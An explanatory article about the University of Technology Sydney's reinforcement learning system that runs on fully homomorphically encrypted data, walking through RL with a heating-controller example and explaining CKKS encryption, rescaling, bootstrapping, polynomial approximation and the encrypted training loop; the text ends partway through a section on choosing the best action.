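# The University of Technology Sydney's reinforcement learning on fully encrypted data

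## What UTS announced, and the ideas needed to follow it

On 18 March 2026 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) announced an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns and makes decisions while its user's data stays encrypted. The system combines two techniques from separate fields. Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose good actions. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. UTS says the combination allows users to have an outside AI system learn to run something for them without showing it the underlying information.

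Three people at UTS led the work: Hoang Dinh and Diep N. Nguyen, both associate professors, and Hieu Nguyen, a PhD student. They worked with Kristin Lauter, who directs research at Meta's AI laboratories in North America, and Miran Kim, a mathematician at Hanyang University in South Korea. The team published its results in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Kim's own publication list gives the title as *Empowering AI with Privacy through Homomorphic Encryption for Secure Deep Reinforcement Learning* and the year as 2025, so the article came out before the announcement. (Hoang Dinh appears there as Dinh Thai Hoang.)

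Lauter and Kim both have long records in the cryptography involved. Meta AI's staff profile *Kristin E. Lauter* lists 22 years at Microsoft Research and includes homomorphic encryption among Lauter's best-known work. Kim interned there under Lauter in 2015, and in 2017 co-wrote the paper that introduced CKKS, a homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers that is now common in encrypted machine learning. The project's institutional home is the Australia Vietnam Strategic Technologies Centre in Hanoi, although Australia's foreign affairs department and Vietnam's science ministry set up the centre mainly around 5G and 6G networks, with Nokia as founding industry partner. Diep Nguyen directs the centre, according to UTS's *Australia Vietnam Strategic Technologies Centre*.

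Stripped of its adjectives, the announcement contains four claims that someone could test:

1. The AI never has the user's data in readable form. The user encrypts everything before sending it, and only the user decrypts the decisions that come back.
2. The team got Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, to work under encryption. UTS calls this the core technical innovation.
3. The system is the world's first to combine DRL with FHE.
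4. It performs "within 10% accuracy of standard, unencrypted techniques".

Diep Nguyen says the work "could be a cornerstone" for generative AI, but UTS mentions no experiment with a generative model.

This account of the system relies on the university's statement, not the journal article, and press coverage adds no independent assessment. El.kz's *Researchers in Australia unveil privacy-preserving AI that learns on encrypted data* (2026) relays a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which relays the statement. Drastic News' *UTS researchers report privacy-preserving AI breakthrough using fully homomorphic encryption* is more careful to attribute each claim to the university, but neither outlet quotes anyone outside the project. El.kz also describes the system as the first privacy-preserving framework for DRL, achieved using FHE, which is a much broader claim than the university's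 claim that it is the first to use FHE.

### A heating controller that learns

Heating a building is a good small example of reinforcement learning because engineers have tried it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that ran the heat pump and underfloor heating of an occupied house for part of a heating season and kept the rooms within their comfort limits.

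The program that does the choosing is the *agent*. At regular intervals it receives a description of the situation, the *state*. For the house, this is a list of numbers giving the indoor temperatures and humidity, the weather outside, the hour and the month. (Strictly, sensors give only a partial view of the state. They may not measure the heat stored in the floor, for instance.) The agent then picks an *action*. Manjavacas and colleagues considered three versions of the action. In the first, the agent sets the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump, from 25 to 45 °C. In the second, the water stays at 35 °C and the agent opens and closes the valves to each circuit. The third combines the two.

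After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that scores how things went. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) has a simple one (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning). For a single room it comes to

$$r = -\,\omega\,\lambda_E\,P \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T\,c(T)$$

Here $P$ is the power the system draws, and $c(T)$ is how many degrees the room's temperature $T$ is outside the band from 20 to 26 °C, or zero if it is inside. The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much energy use counts relative to comfort. The constants $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_T$ put kilowatts and degrees on a common scale. Neither term can be positive, so the highest possible reward is zero, which the system earns when the room is comfortable and it uses no electricity.

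The agent cannot just choose the action with the highest immediate reward. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose $\omega = 0.5$, both constants are 1, the room starts at 18 °C, and the heating draws 2 kilowatts. An hour of heating brings the room to 21 °C, and an unheated room loses a degree an hour. Switching the heating on scores $-0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 2 = -2$ in the first hour, while leaving it off scores $-1$. If the heating then stays off, the heated room is at 21 and then 20 °C over the next two hours, with a reward of zero each time. The unheated room falls to 17 and then 16 °C, scoring $-1.5$ and $-2$. Over three hours, the total is $-2$ with the early heating and $-4.5$ without it.

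So what the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so the heating stays off. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the comparison is between $-2$ and roughly $-3.97$, so the heating turns on.

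The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the policy often starts as a random assignment of actions to states. The agent acts, collects rewards, and shifts the policy towards the actions that led to higher returns. It doesn't have to be told the right water temperature for a windy morning in February, but it needs many rounds of experience and a reward that someone has to supply.

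### What the neural network adds

The most direct way to store a policy is a table with one row per state. *Learning to Play* (2026) contrasts such lookup tables, which are exact, with neural networks, which approximate. A table for a real building would be far too large. Ten sensor readings, each rounded to only 20 levels, give $20^{10}$ combinations, or about ten trillion rows, and the agent would never visit most of them.

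A neural network replaces the table with a formula. It multiplies the numerical readings by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers. The last layer outputs either an action or an estimate of the return from each possible action. Similar readings tend to produce similar outputs, so what the agent learns at 18.0 °C also helps at 18.1 °C, even if it has never encountered that exact temperature. Reinforcement learning that uses a network in this way is called *deep* reinforcement learning.

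Training consists of changing the weights. The training algorithm uses a batch of experience to work out, for each weight, which direction of small change would improve the result and how steeply. This slope is the gradient. The algorithm moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves the result, then repeats the process with fresh experience. Adam, the algorithm in the second UTS claim, is one method for deciding how far to move each weight.

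### Why the data leaves the building

None of this raises a privacy problem if the building's owner trains the network on their own computer. But many organisations lack the computing power to train large models and have to use cloud providers, as Zhou points out in the University of Maryland's *Advancing Practical Privacy for Machine Learning*. Using the cloud for heating control can also save money. Feng and Nekouei (2023) observe in *A Privacy-Preserving Framework for Cloud-Based HVAC Control* that a cloud service can roll out one control strategy across many buildings more cheaply than someone could upgrade the computer in each.

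The readings are worth protecting, even if they look dull, because they can reveal how many people are in a building. People breathe out carbon dioxide, so Feng and Nekouei trained a neural network to estimate the number of occupants from CO₂ measurements alone, and its estimates were right 92.1% of the time. The measurements came from a building simulator, and estimates might be less accurate in a draughty real office with badly calibrated sensors. But even much worse estimates would let an outsider work out when a house is empty. Although head counts contain no names, *Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control* (2016) warns that someone who combines them with a little outside information can reconstruct the movements of individual occupants.

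Reinforcement learning exposes more data because whoever trains the agent ordinarily handles the actions and rewards as well as the states. The reward in the formula above is calculated from the room's temperature and the power draw. The actions can also reveal private information. For example, if a controller turns the heating down at half past eight every weekday, someone could infer the household's routine without any sensor readings.

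Manjavacas and colleagues trained their heating agent in a digital twin, a simulation of the specific building, because learning directly in a real building takes too much data and time. They then installed the finished policy with no further training. An outside trainer using this approach would need the simulation but not live data from the house. In the process UTS describes, by contrast, the user keeps sending encrypted information about the running system and applying the decisions that come back until performance is good enough. The privacy gain is largest where no good simulator exists, or where the simulator itself contains private information.

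### Encryption, ordinary and fully homomorphic

Encryption turns readable data, the *plaintext*, into an unreadable form, the *ciphertext*, using a *key*, which in practice is a long string of digits. Anyone with the right key can recover the plaintext, but to anyone else the ciphertext should look like noise. Many schemes, including those used for FHE, have a public key that can only encrypt and a secret key that decrypts. For example, encrypting a temperature of 18.5 °C produces a large block of meaningless numbers, from which the owner of the secret key can recover the 18.5.

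Cloud services already encrypt data in storage and in transit. But somebody also has to use the data, as Cerf (2026) explains in *Protecting cloud data the moment encryption stops*. A conventional cloud heating controller receives its readings over an encrypted connection, decrypts them, and feeds them to the network as plaintext. From then on, the household depends on the provider's good conduct and security. Stronger encryption on the connection would not remove this dependence, since the provider has the key.

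Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need for that decryption. Hong (2025), in *Recent advances of privacy-preserving machine learning based on (Fully) Homomorphic Encryption*, traces the idea to a 1978 proposal by Ron Rivest and colleagues. Two ciphertexts go into a special addition or multiplication, and out comes a new ciphertext that contains the sum or product of the hidden numbers. For addition:

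$$\text{Dec}\big(\text{Enc}(a) \oplus \text{Enc}(b)\big) = a + b$$

where Enc and Dec stand for encrypting and decrypting, and $\oplus$ is the addition that works on ciphertexts. (In CKKS the two sides agree only approximately.) The machine that performs the addition never learns $a$, $b$ or the result, and has no use for the secret key. "Fully" means that such steps can be chained into arbitrary computations, at a heavy price in time and computing power. When UTS says that its AI learns without "seeing" the data, this is the literal content of the phrase: the program handles ciphertexts from start to finish.

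For their own controller, Feng and Nekouei encrypted a simulated building's temperature and CO₂ readings with CKKS and sent them to the cloud, which computed the required airflow in encrypted form. The building decrypted the result and applied it. The cloud could not do the simple step of keeping the airflow between a minimum and a maximum, because that takes a comparison and the cloud could only add and multiply. So it sent the encrypted number back to the building, which decrypted it, trimmed it to the permitted range, encrypted it again and returned it. The cloud's computation was also simpler than the one UTS describes, because it used a fixed physical model of the walls and rooms. A learning agent also has to keep changing its network's weights, and Adam's rule for changing them involves dividing by a square root.

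## How computation on encrypted numbers works

In Feng and Nekouei's system, the cloud could not cap an encrypted number at a maximum because of how the ciphertexts are built. The same structure makes the Adam optimizer hard to run on encrypted data.

UTS says it uses FHE but doesn't name the scheme. Work on encrypted reinforcement learning usually uses CKKS, as in *Encrypted Value Iteration and Temporal Difference Learning over Leveled Homomorphic Encryption* (Suh and Tanaka, 2021) and *Relative Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Encrypted Policy Synthesis* (Suh, Jang and colleagues, 2025). Miran Kim, a member of the UTS team, also co-invented CKKS. It is therefore the most useful scheme to understand, though the UTS system may use a different one.

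### What makes a scheme homomorphic

An ordinary public-key scheme has three algorithms: Encrypt, Decrypt, and KeyGen, which produces the public key $pk$ and the secret key $sk$. A homomorphic scheme has a fourth, Evaluate, which Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, defines by what comes out of it. Evaluate takes the public key, a function $f$ and ciphertexts $c_1, \dots, c_t$ of the messages $m_1, \dots, m_t$. Its output is a ciphertext that decrypts to the value of the function:

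$$\text{Dec}\big(sk,\ \text{Evaluate}(pk, f, c_1, \dots, c_t)\big) = f(m_1, \dots, m_t)$$

This has to hold for every $f$ in some set of permitted functions.

This definition alone is too easy to satisfy. Evaluate could return the original ciphertexts with a description of $f$, leaving the user to decrypt the messages and do the calculation. So Gentry also requires compactness, which means the output must be no bigger than a fresh ciphertext and no slower to decrypt, however complicated $f$ is.

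The scheme also has to be secure enough that an attacker who picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them can't tell which it is meaningfully better than by guessing. This requires fresh randomness in each encryption. If 18.5 always produced the same ciphertext, a server could encrypt every plausible temperature with the public key and look for a match.

The set of permitted functions decides what kind of homomorphic encryption a scheme offers. LIMSWiki's *Homomorphic encryption* distinguishes four:

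| Kind | What it can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partially homomorphic | Only sums or only products, in any number | Paillier (sums), unpadded RSA (products) |
| Somewhat homomorphic | Sums and products, but only in some computations | Boneh–Goh–Nissim (any number of sums, one product) |
| Leveled | Any mix of sums and products up to a preset depth | CKKS without bootstrapping |
| Fully homomorphic | Any mix, to any depth | CKKS with bootstrapping |

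A method that supports only one operation on encrypted numbers can be simple. Unpadded RSA, which supports multiplication, encrypts a number by raising it to a public power and keeping the remainder after division by a public modulus. With a toy modulus of 33 and a power of 3, the number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31 (64 less 33). Multiplying the two ciphertexts gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, the same result as encrypting $2 \times 4 = 8$ directly. Unpadded RSA has no similar way to add encrypted numbers, and because it uses no randomness, it also fails the security test.

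Cryptographers needed three decades to realise the 1978 proposal of Rivest and colleagues. Halevi's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) recounts the partial successes, such as the 2005 scheme of Boneh, Goh and Nissim in the table. Craig Gentry described the first plausible fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. It was too slow to be practical, but from 2011 Zvika Brakerski, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and others produced far more efficient schemes that also rested on better-studied assumptions. Those schemes suited whole numbers. In 2017, *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, by Cheon, Kim and colleagues, introduced CKKS, a scheme for the numbers that sensors and neural networks produce, which are rarely whole and never exact.

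### How noise hides a number

CKKS is a *lattice-based* scheme, named after the geometric problem that an attacker would have to solve. Such schemes hide a message by adding a large random-looking mask and a small random error to it. In a simplified version that can be worked through on a pocket calculator, the secret key is a single number, $s = 1237$, and all arithmetic is modulo $q = 10{,}000$, which means keeping only the last four digits (and adding 10,000 to anything negative).

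To encrypt a reading $m$, the user multiplies it by a scale factor $\Delta = 100$, so that 18.5 °C becomes 1850. Next the user adds a small random error $e$, the *noise*. Finally the user picks a random number $a$ and adds the mask $a \cdot s$. The ciphertext is the pair $(a, b)$, where

$$b = a \cdot s + \Delta m + e \pmod q$$

With $a = 4321$ and $e = 3$, the mask is 5,345,077, which shortens to 5077. Then $b$ is $5077 + 1853 = 6930$. Anyone who has $s$ can work out the mask from $a$, subtract it from $b$ and recover 1853, or 18.53 °C. To anyone else, $a$ and $b$ look like random four-digit numbers.

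Now take a second room at 20.0 °C, with $a = 7056$ and $e = -2$. The server adds the two ciphertexts part by part:

| | Scaled message | Noise | Ciphertext $(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, 18.5 °C | 1850 | 3 | (4321, 6930) |
| Room 2, 20.0 °C | 2000 | −2 | (7056, 270) |
| Sum | 3850 | 1 | (1377, 7200) |

To decrypt the sum, the user computes the new mask, $1377 \times 1237 = 1{,}703{,}349$, and keeps the last four digits, 3349. Subtracting this from 7200 gives 3851, which stands for 38.51. The true total is 38.5.

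The noise in the two readings also adds up, but this does little harm. If both readings are positive, the sum grows along with its noise, so the sum's percentage error is no larger than that of the less accurate reading.

Without noise, the scheme would be insecure. Each ciphertext of a known message would give an attacker an exact linear equation in the secret key. In the toy example, one or two such equations would be enough to find the key. A real key consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the attacker would need that many equations, but a computer could still solve them quickly. Noise makes each equation slightly inaccurate. Solving the system means multiplying equations by large numbers and subtracting them from one another, which magnifies the small errors until they obscure the answer.

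The toy version needs the secret key to encrypt. To create a public key, the user can publish a batch of encryptions of zero. Anyone can then encrypt a message by adding up a random selection of these, which gives a new encryption of zero, and adding the scaled message to it. The toy public-key scheme in Pathak's *Notes on Lattices, Homomorphic Encryption, and CKKS* (2022) works this way.

CKKS also produces small errors like the extra hundredth in the toy example's 38.51. *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* (2024) notes that other schemes, such as BGV and BFV, are exact. CKKS leaves the noise in the answer, where it acts as one more rounding error. Ordinary computer arithmetic on decimals also rounds at every step, and Cheon and colleagues show that a chain of encrypted multiplications can be done with a loss of at most one more binary digit of precision than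 the same chain on unencrypted data.

### Why multiplication uses up a budget

When the server multiplies two ciphertexts, the hidden numbers multiply, noise included:

$$(\Delta m_1 + e_1)(\Delta m_2 + e_2) = \Delta^2 m_1 m_2 + \Delta(m_1 e_2 + m_2 e_1) + e_1 e_2$$

Multiplying the two rooms' numbers gives $1853 \times 1998 = 3{,}702{,}294$. The product of two temperatures has no physical meaning, but a neural network routinely multiplies readings by weights. The scale factor is now $100^2$, so the result stands for about 370.23, where the correct product is 370. That error is tolerable, but the number is too large for arithmetic modulo 10,000, which would keep only 2294 and lose the leading digits, 370.

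The user therefore has to start with a much larger modulus, say $10^{10}$. After the multiplication, the server *rescales* the ciphertext by dividing both of its parts by $\Delta$ and rounding them. The hidden number falls to about 37,023, which again stands for 370.23 at the original scale of 100. But rescaling also divides the modulus by 100, from $10^{10}$ to $10^8$. The rounding adds another error, which CKKS keeps small by using secret keys made up of 0s, 1s and −1s.

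Each round of multiplying and rescaling removes two digits from the modulus and uses up one *level*, so the server can perform only a limited number of rounds. *TETRIS* (2024) places the limit at the point where the modulus has fallen below $\Delta^2$, after which the server cannot rescale and so cannot multiply again. Without rescaling, the digits would run out much faster. Three successive squarings would take the scale factor from 100 to $10^4$, then $10^8$, then $10^{16}$.

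One detail is missing from this account, namely how the server multiplies the hidden numbers when it cannot see them. Decrypting a ciphertext means computing $b - a s$, so the server needs a ciphertext for the product

$$(b_1 - a_1 s)(b_2 - a_2 s) = b_1 b_2 - (a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1)\,s + a_1 a_2\, s^2$$

The server can calculate $b_1 b_2$, $a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1$ and $a_1 a_2$ from the ciphertexts alone. The result has three parts because of the $s^2$. To handle this, the user publishes an *evaluation key* in advance, which is essentially an encryption of $s^2$. The server uses this key to merge the third part into the other two, which returns the ciphertext to its normal form but adds a little extra noise.

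The size of the budget that a computation needs depends on its multiplicative depth, which is the number of multiplications that must follow one another. It is not the total number of multiplications. Take $x^8$. Someone who multiplies by $x$ over and over gets $x^2$, $x^3$, $x^4$ and so on up to $x^8$, which takes seven multiplications in a row, so the depth is seven. Squaring gets there in three:

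$$x \;\to\; x^2 \;\to\; x^4 \;\to\; x^8$$

In the toy scheme, the slow route would use up fourteen digits of the modulus, while the fast route would use up six. The saving grows with the power. Cheon and colleagues computed $x^{1024}$ in ten levels and showed that any polynomial of degree $d$ needs only $\log_2 d$ levels, rounded up.

The number of multiplications still affects the running time. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) reduces that number with the Paterson–Stockmeyer algorithm, which groups the terms of a polynomial so that evaluating one of degree $d$ takes roughly $\sqrt{2d}$ multiplications between ciphertexts, plus a smaller logarithmic term. For degree 128, the main term is 16.

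### Thousands of numbers in one ciphertext

In real CKKS, $a$, $b$ and $s$ are polynomials with $N$ coefficients each, where $N$ is a power of two such as 32,768. This lets a single ciphertext hold up to $N/2$ separate numbers, in positions called *slots*.

Before encrypting a list of numbers, the user finds a polynomial that takes those numbers as its values at $N/2$ fixed points. (The points and, in general, the slots are complex numbers, which is why $N$ coefficients yield only $N/2$ slots.) The user then scales the polynomial by $\Delta$ and rounds its coefficients. Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point, so one operation on ciphertexts acts on all the slots at once. Cheon and colleagues computed $x^{1024}$ for 16,384 values of $x$ simultaneously.

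To combine numbers in different slots, CKKS needs a third operation, *rotation*, which shifts every number along by some number of places. Suppose a ciphertext holds the temperatures of four rooms, (18, 19, 20, 21), and the server has to add them up. It rotates a copy by two places, giving (20, 21, 18, 19), and adds it to the original to get (38, 40, 38, 40). It then rotates a copy of that result by one place and adds again, which puts 78 in every slot. A neural network layer multiplies readings by weights slot by slot, then sums the products in this way. The rotations and additions use no levels.

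Packing works best when there is plenty of similar data to process together, such as a large batch of past experience. A single thermostat reading leaves most of the slots unused.

Depth also affects the size of $N$. For a given amount of noise, a longer modulus makes the encryption easier to attack, and a larger $N$ compensates for this. Cheon and colleagues needed a modulus of 150 binary digits and $N = 8192$ to compute $x^{16}$. For $x^{1024}$ they needed 440 binary digits, with 40 for each of ten levels and 40 for the final result, and $N$ rose to 32,768. Every ciphertext then had four times as many coefficients, each about three times as long. A deep computation therefore takes longer at each step, in addition to having more steps.

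### What bootstrapping restores

A user who knows the depth of a computation in advance can choose a modulus large enough for it. This is impractical for training a network, because each weight update starts from the result of the last one. If the weights stay encrypted throughout, the depth keeps growing and eventually exceeds what any fixed modulus can support.

The simplest solution is to send the ciphertext back to the user, who decrypts it and encrypts it afresh. In 2009, Gentry discovered that the server can do something equivalent on its own. He explains it with the analogy of a jeweller who distrusts her workers. She locks the gold in a transparent box with built-in gloves, so that they can work on it without removing it, but the gloves stiffen after a minute. So she also gives them a second glove box, with the key to the first locked inside. When the first pair of gloves stiffens,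 the worker puts the first box into the second, opens it there using the second pair of gloves, and continues working.

In the encrypted version, the user publishes an encryption of the secret key. Decryption is itself a computation that takes the ciphertext and the secret key as inputs. The server has the ciphertext that has accumulated noise and the encrypted key, so it can run the decryption procedure homomorphically. The output is a new encryption of the same message. Decryption removes the old noise, so the only noise in the new ciphertext comes from running the procedure.

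This is called *bootstrapping*, and it works if the scheme can evaluate its own decryption procedure with enough noise budget left for at least one more operation. Gentry's early schemes fell just short of that, so he had to simplify their decryption before they could be bootstrapped.

Gentry says that publishing an encryption of a key under that same key leads to no known attack on most schemes, though it is typically difficult to prove safe. A more cautious user can instead use a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but the chain's length must match the depth of the computation.

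Unlike Gentry's original bootstrapping, CKKS bootstrapping does not remove the noise, because CKKS mixes it with the message and decrypting does not separate the two. Instead, the server restores the levels by moving the ciphertext from its shrunken modulus back to a large one, so that multiplication can continue. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), which describes running the language model Llama 3 8B on encrypted input, notes that each refresh even adds some approximation error.

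Bootstrapping also spends part of what it restores. *Orion* (2023) gives the balance as

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L - L_{\text{boot}}$$

where $L$ is the full number of levels and $L_{\text{boot}}$ is the number that the procedure itself consumes. To take invented figures, a ciphertext with 25 levels and a procedure that uses 15 leaves 10 for useful work between refreshes. That would be enough for one $x^{1024}$. Engineers have made the procedure much faster (the title of *TUTTI* (2026) advertises under 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor), but it remains expensive next to an addition or a multiplication, and designers of encrypted algorithms still try hard to keep depth down.

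### Functions that sums and products cannot reach

Any combination of additions and multiplications gives a polynomial, an expression like $3x^2 - x + 5$, and rotation only moves numbers around. The larger of two numbers, their quotient, a square root and the result of a comparison are not polynomials, so the server cannot compute them exactly with these operations. This is why Feng and Nekouei's cloud could not cap the airflow. The same problem arises in almost every layer of a neural network, because the nonlinear function between layers is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

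FHE is meant to allow any computation, and it can if each ciphertext holds one bit, 0 or 1. Then "$x$ and $y$" is $xy$, "not $x$" is $1 - x$, and "$x$ or $y$" is $1 - (1-x)(1-y)$. From these, the server can build any program, including comparisons. But a CKKS slot holds a real number rather than a bit, and the server can't directly access its digits. Khan, Budzys and colleagues (2024), in *Wildest Dreams*, identify another scheme, TFHE, as the exception that can handle nonlinear functions. According to LIMSWiki, however, schemes of this type pack few numbers into a ciphertext and often bootstrap after every operation.

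Encryption also rules out ordinary branching. The server cannot read the temperature, so a program cannot do one thing if the room is cold and another if it is warm. Instead, the program has to compute both outcomes and combine them.

One solution is to leave the difficult step to the user. In Suh and Tanaka's system, the cloud computes the estimated value of each action, and the user decrypts these values and picks the largest. Another is to change the problem, as Suh, Jang and colleagues did by choosing a special formulation of reinforcement learning that removes the minimum from the calculation. The third and most general is *polynomial approximation*, which replaces the function with a polynomial that stays close to it over some interval.

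A common choice is the minimax polynomial, which has the smallest maximum error on the interval among all polynomials up to a given degree. Outside the interval, its error can be very large. Woo, Ryu and Kim (2026), in *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption*, fitted a polynomial of degree 14 to ReLU between −1 and 1, where it works well. At 1.5, where the correct output is 1.5, its error is about 4,090. Since everything is encrypted, the server cannot detect that an input is out of range, and the wrong value passes into the next layer.

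A wider interval is safer but less accurate. For ReLU, Woo and colleagues prove that making the interval ten times as wide makes the worst error ten times as large if the degree stays the same. Raising the degree reduces the error but uses more multiplications and eventually more levels. Another polynomial can first bring inputs that fall outside the interval back towards it. This replaces a very large error with a moderate one, but adds depth.

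Division shows the same trade-off in numbers small enough to check. Cheon and colleagues compute $1/x$ by setting $y = 1 - x$ and using

$$\frac{1}{x} \approx (1 + y)(1 + y^2)(1 + y^4)$$

which takes three levels. At $x = 0.8$ this gives $1.2 \times 1.04 \times 1.0016 = 1.2499968$, and the true answer is 1.25. At $x = 0.1$ it gives about 5.7, and the true answer is 10. Further factors would close the gap, at one more level each, but the closer $x$ comes to zero, the more of them it takes. Adam's inverse square root has the same trouble near zero, and UTS says that its redesigned algorithm avoids the need for a high-degree polynomial there.

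### The assumption behind the security

The security of CKKS rests on the unproven assumption that a problem called *ring learning with errors* (ring-LWE) is hard. In this problem, an attacker must distinguish many pairs $(a, b)$, where $a$ is a random polynomial and $b = a \cdot s + e$ for a fixed secret $s$ and a small error $e$ chosen afresh for each pair, from pairs in which $b$ is also random. If no efficient algorithm can do this, $a \cdot s + e$ hides any message the user adds to it as well as a random mask would.

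Cryptographers trust the assumption both because attacks have failed so far and because it is linked to hard problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of points you get by adding whole-number multiples of a few given vectors, like the corners of the tiles on an endless floor. Finding the corner nearest to a given one is easy on a floor but appears to be extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. Pathak describes Oded Regev's proof that an efficient algorithm for learning with errors, the version of the problem without polynomials, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating hard lattice problems of this kind. A similar theorem for ring-LWE concerns lattices with additional algebraic structure. Problems on these lattices might be easier, although nobody has shown that they are.

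Researchers keep testing how large a lattice problem they can solve. In March 2026 XJTLU (2026), a university in Suzhou, announced that its researchers had used 16 consumer graphics cards to crack Kyber-256-k1. This is a scaled-down challenge version of Kyber, the lattice-based encryption that the United States has standardised to resist quantum computers. The same laboratory had earlier solved shortest-vector problems in dimensions 200 and 210. The smallest standardised version of Kyber has twice the dimension of the cracked version, and the difficulty of known attacks rises exponentially with dimension. CKKS uses dimensions in the thousands, but its very long modulus cancels some of the security this adds, so its security depends on both dimension and modulus.

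## The learning loop: who encrypts, who computes and who decrypts

UTS describes a loop in which the user sends encrypted information to an external AI agent, which learns from it and returns an encrypted decision for the user to apply. They repeat this until the system performs as well as the user wants.

With the heating controller, the user is the household and the agent runs on a provider's server. Suppose that the agent can only switch the heating on or off, that it decides once an hour, and that the invented figures from the earlier example still apply (2 kilowatts, $\omega = 0.5$, both constants 1). One round then looks like this:

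| Step | What the household has | What the server has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure | The secret key and a reading of 18.5 °C | The network and the public keys |
| 2. Encrypt and send | The same | The reading, as a ciphertext |
| 3. Run the network | The same | An encrypted decision |
| 4. Return and decrypt | The decision: "on" | Its copy of the encrypted decision |
| 5. Heat for an hour | A new reading of 21.5 °C and a reward of −1.75 | Nothing new |
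| 6. Encrypt and report | The same | The new reading and the reward, as ciphertexts |
| 7. Learn | Nothing new | Updated weights, as ciphertexts |

UTS does not say who calculates the reward. The table follows *Encrypted Linear Contextual Bandit* (Garcelon, Perchet and Pirotta, 2021), in which users observe the reward themselves and encrypt it before sending it. (A contextual bandit is a simpler relative of reinforcement learning, in which an action earns a reward but does not affect the next situation.) This arrangement suits a heating system because the comfort penalty involves a comparison, which is easy for the household but hard for the server to compute on encrypted data.

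The weights in step 7 are ciphertexts because adding an encrypted correction to a readable weight gives an encrypted weight. After the first update, the provider can no longer read the network it is training. It also can't easily pool what it learns from different customers, since ciphertexts made with different keys do not combine. Garcelon and colleagues suggest converting them all to a common key through a trusted third party. Without a method like this, a provider serving a hundred houses would have to train a hundred networks and lose some of the savings that make cloud control attractive.

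The household also has to decide when to stop training, because the server cannot see whether the rewards are improving. In ordinary training, an engineer watches the results and adjusts the settings if learning stalls. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, decrypts intermediate results to check accuracy. Mihara warns, however, that in real use the key owner should run such checks, and that they must not appear in the server's logs.

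### Inference, training and reinforcement learning

People use the phrase "AI on encrypted data" for three tasks of very different difficulty.

The easiest task is encrypted inference, running a finished network on an encrypted query. The weights never change, so an engineer knows the depth of the whole computation in advance. The provider can usually keep the weights in plaintext too, as *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does, encrypting only the query and everything computed from it. Its software processes a prompt for Llama 3 8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, in 43 seconds on a set of graphics processors.

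Encrypted training on a fixed dataset also changes the weights. The user uploads the encrypted examples and their correct answers, the server can then work alone, and the user decrypts the trained network at the end. Mihara trained a small network this way to recognise handwritten digits. Training took ten passes through 4,800 images, with 1,000 updates in about 49 minutes on one graphics card. The network then classified 90.35% of the test images correctly, compared with 90.41% for an identical network trained on plaintext.

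In encrypted reinforcement learning, the data do not exist when training starts, because the agent's decisions determine which data it gets. If it keeps the heating off every night, it never learns how warm the house would have been at dawn with the heating on. The user therefore can't upload everything once and come back for the result, because somebody has to carry out each decision and report what happened.

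The server must also process single states quickly, because each decision concerns one house at one moment, while learning works best on large batches. These requirements conflict in encrypted computation. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026), in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, cite a system that classifies a single encrypted image in 255 seconds. Their own system averages 8.86 seconds per image, but only in batches of 512, so the whole batch takes about 76 minutes. They consider efficient batch processing a prerequisite for practical encrypted training, and say it is much less mature than single-input processing.

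A reinforcement learning agent that "works on encrypted data" may learn from that data or only perform inference on it. *Implementation of real-time learning on homomorphically encrypted visual inputs*, a study from BRAC University in Bangladesh, has one agent of each kind. Both receive encrypted images and return encrypted actions. The first learned from plain data beforehand, so the server performs only encrypted inference, while the second works entirely on ciphertexts. UTS says its agent learns from the encrypted data, which is harder than encrypted inference.

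*SARSA(0) Reinforcement Learning over Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Suh and Tanaka, 2020) describes another way to divide the work. The cloud only improves the estimates behind the policy, and the user downloads them and chooses actions locally, so a slow server delays learning but not acting. In the loop that UTS describes, the external agent makes the decisions, so the user has to wait for each one. Home heating can tolerate a longer wait than a self-driving car because a house can take an hour to warm up.

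### Picking the best of several actions

If the network estimates a return for each action, something has to find the largest estimate. For two numbers, the maximum is

$$\max(a, b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}\,\text{sign}(a-b)$$

where the sign function is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. With the three-hour totals from the earlier heating example, −2 and −4.5, this gives $-3.25 + 1.25 = -2$. Everything in the formula is easy under encryption except the sign. It jumps at zero, and polynomials cannot jump, so a close approximation takes a high degree and many levels.

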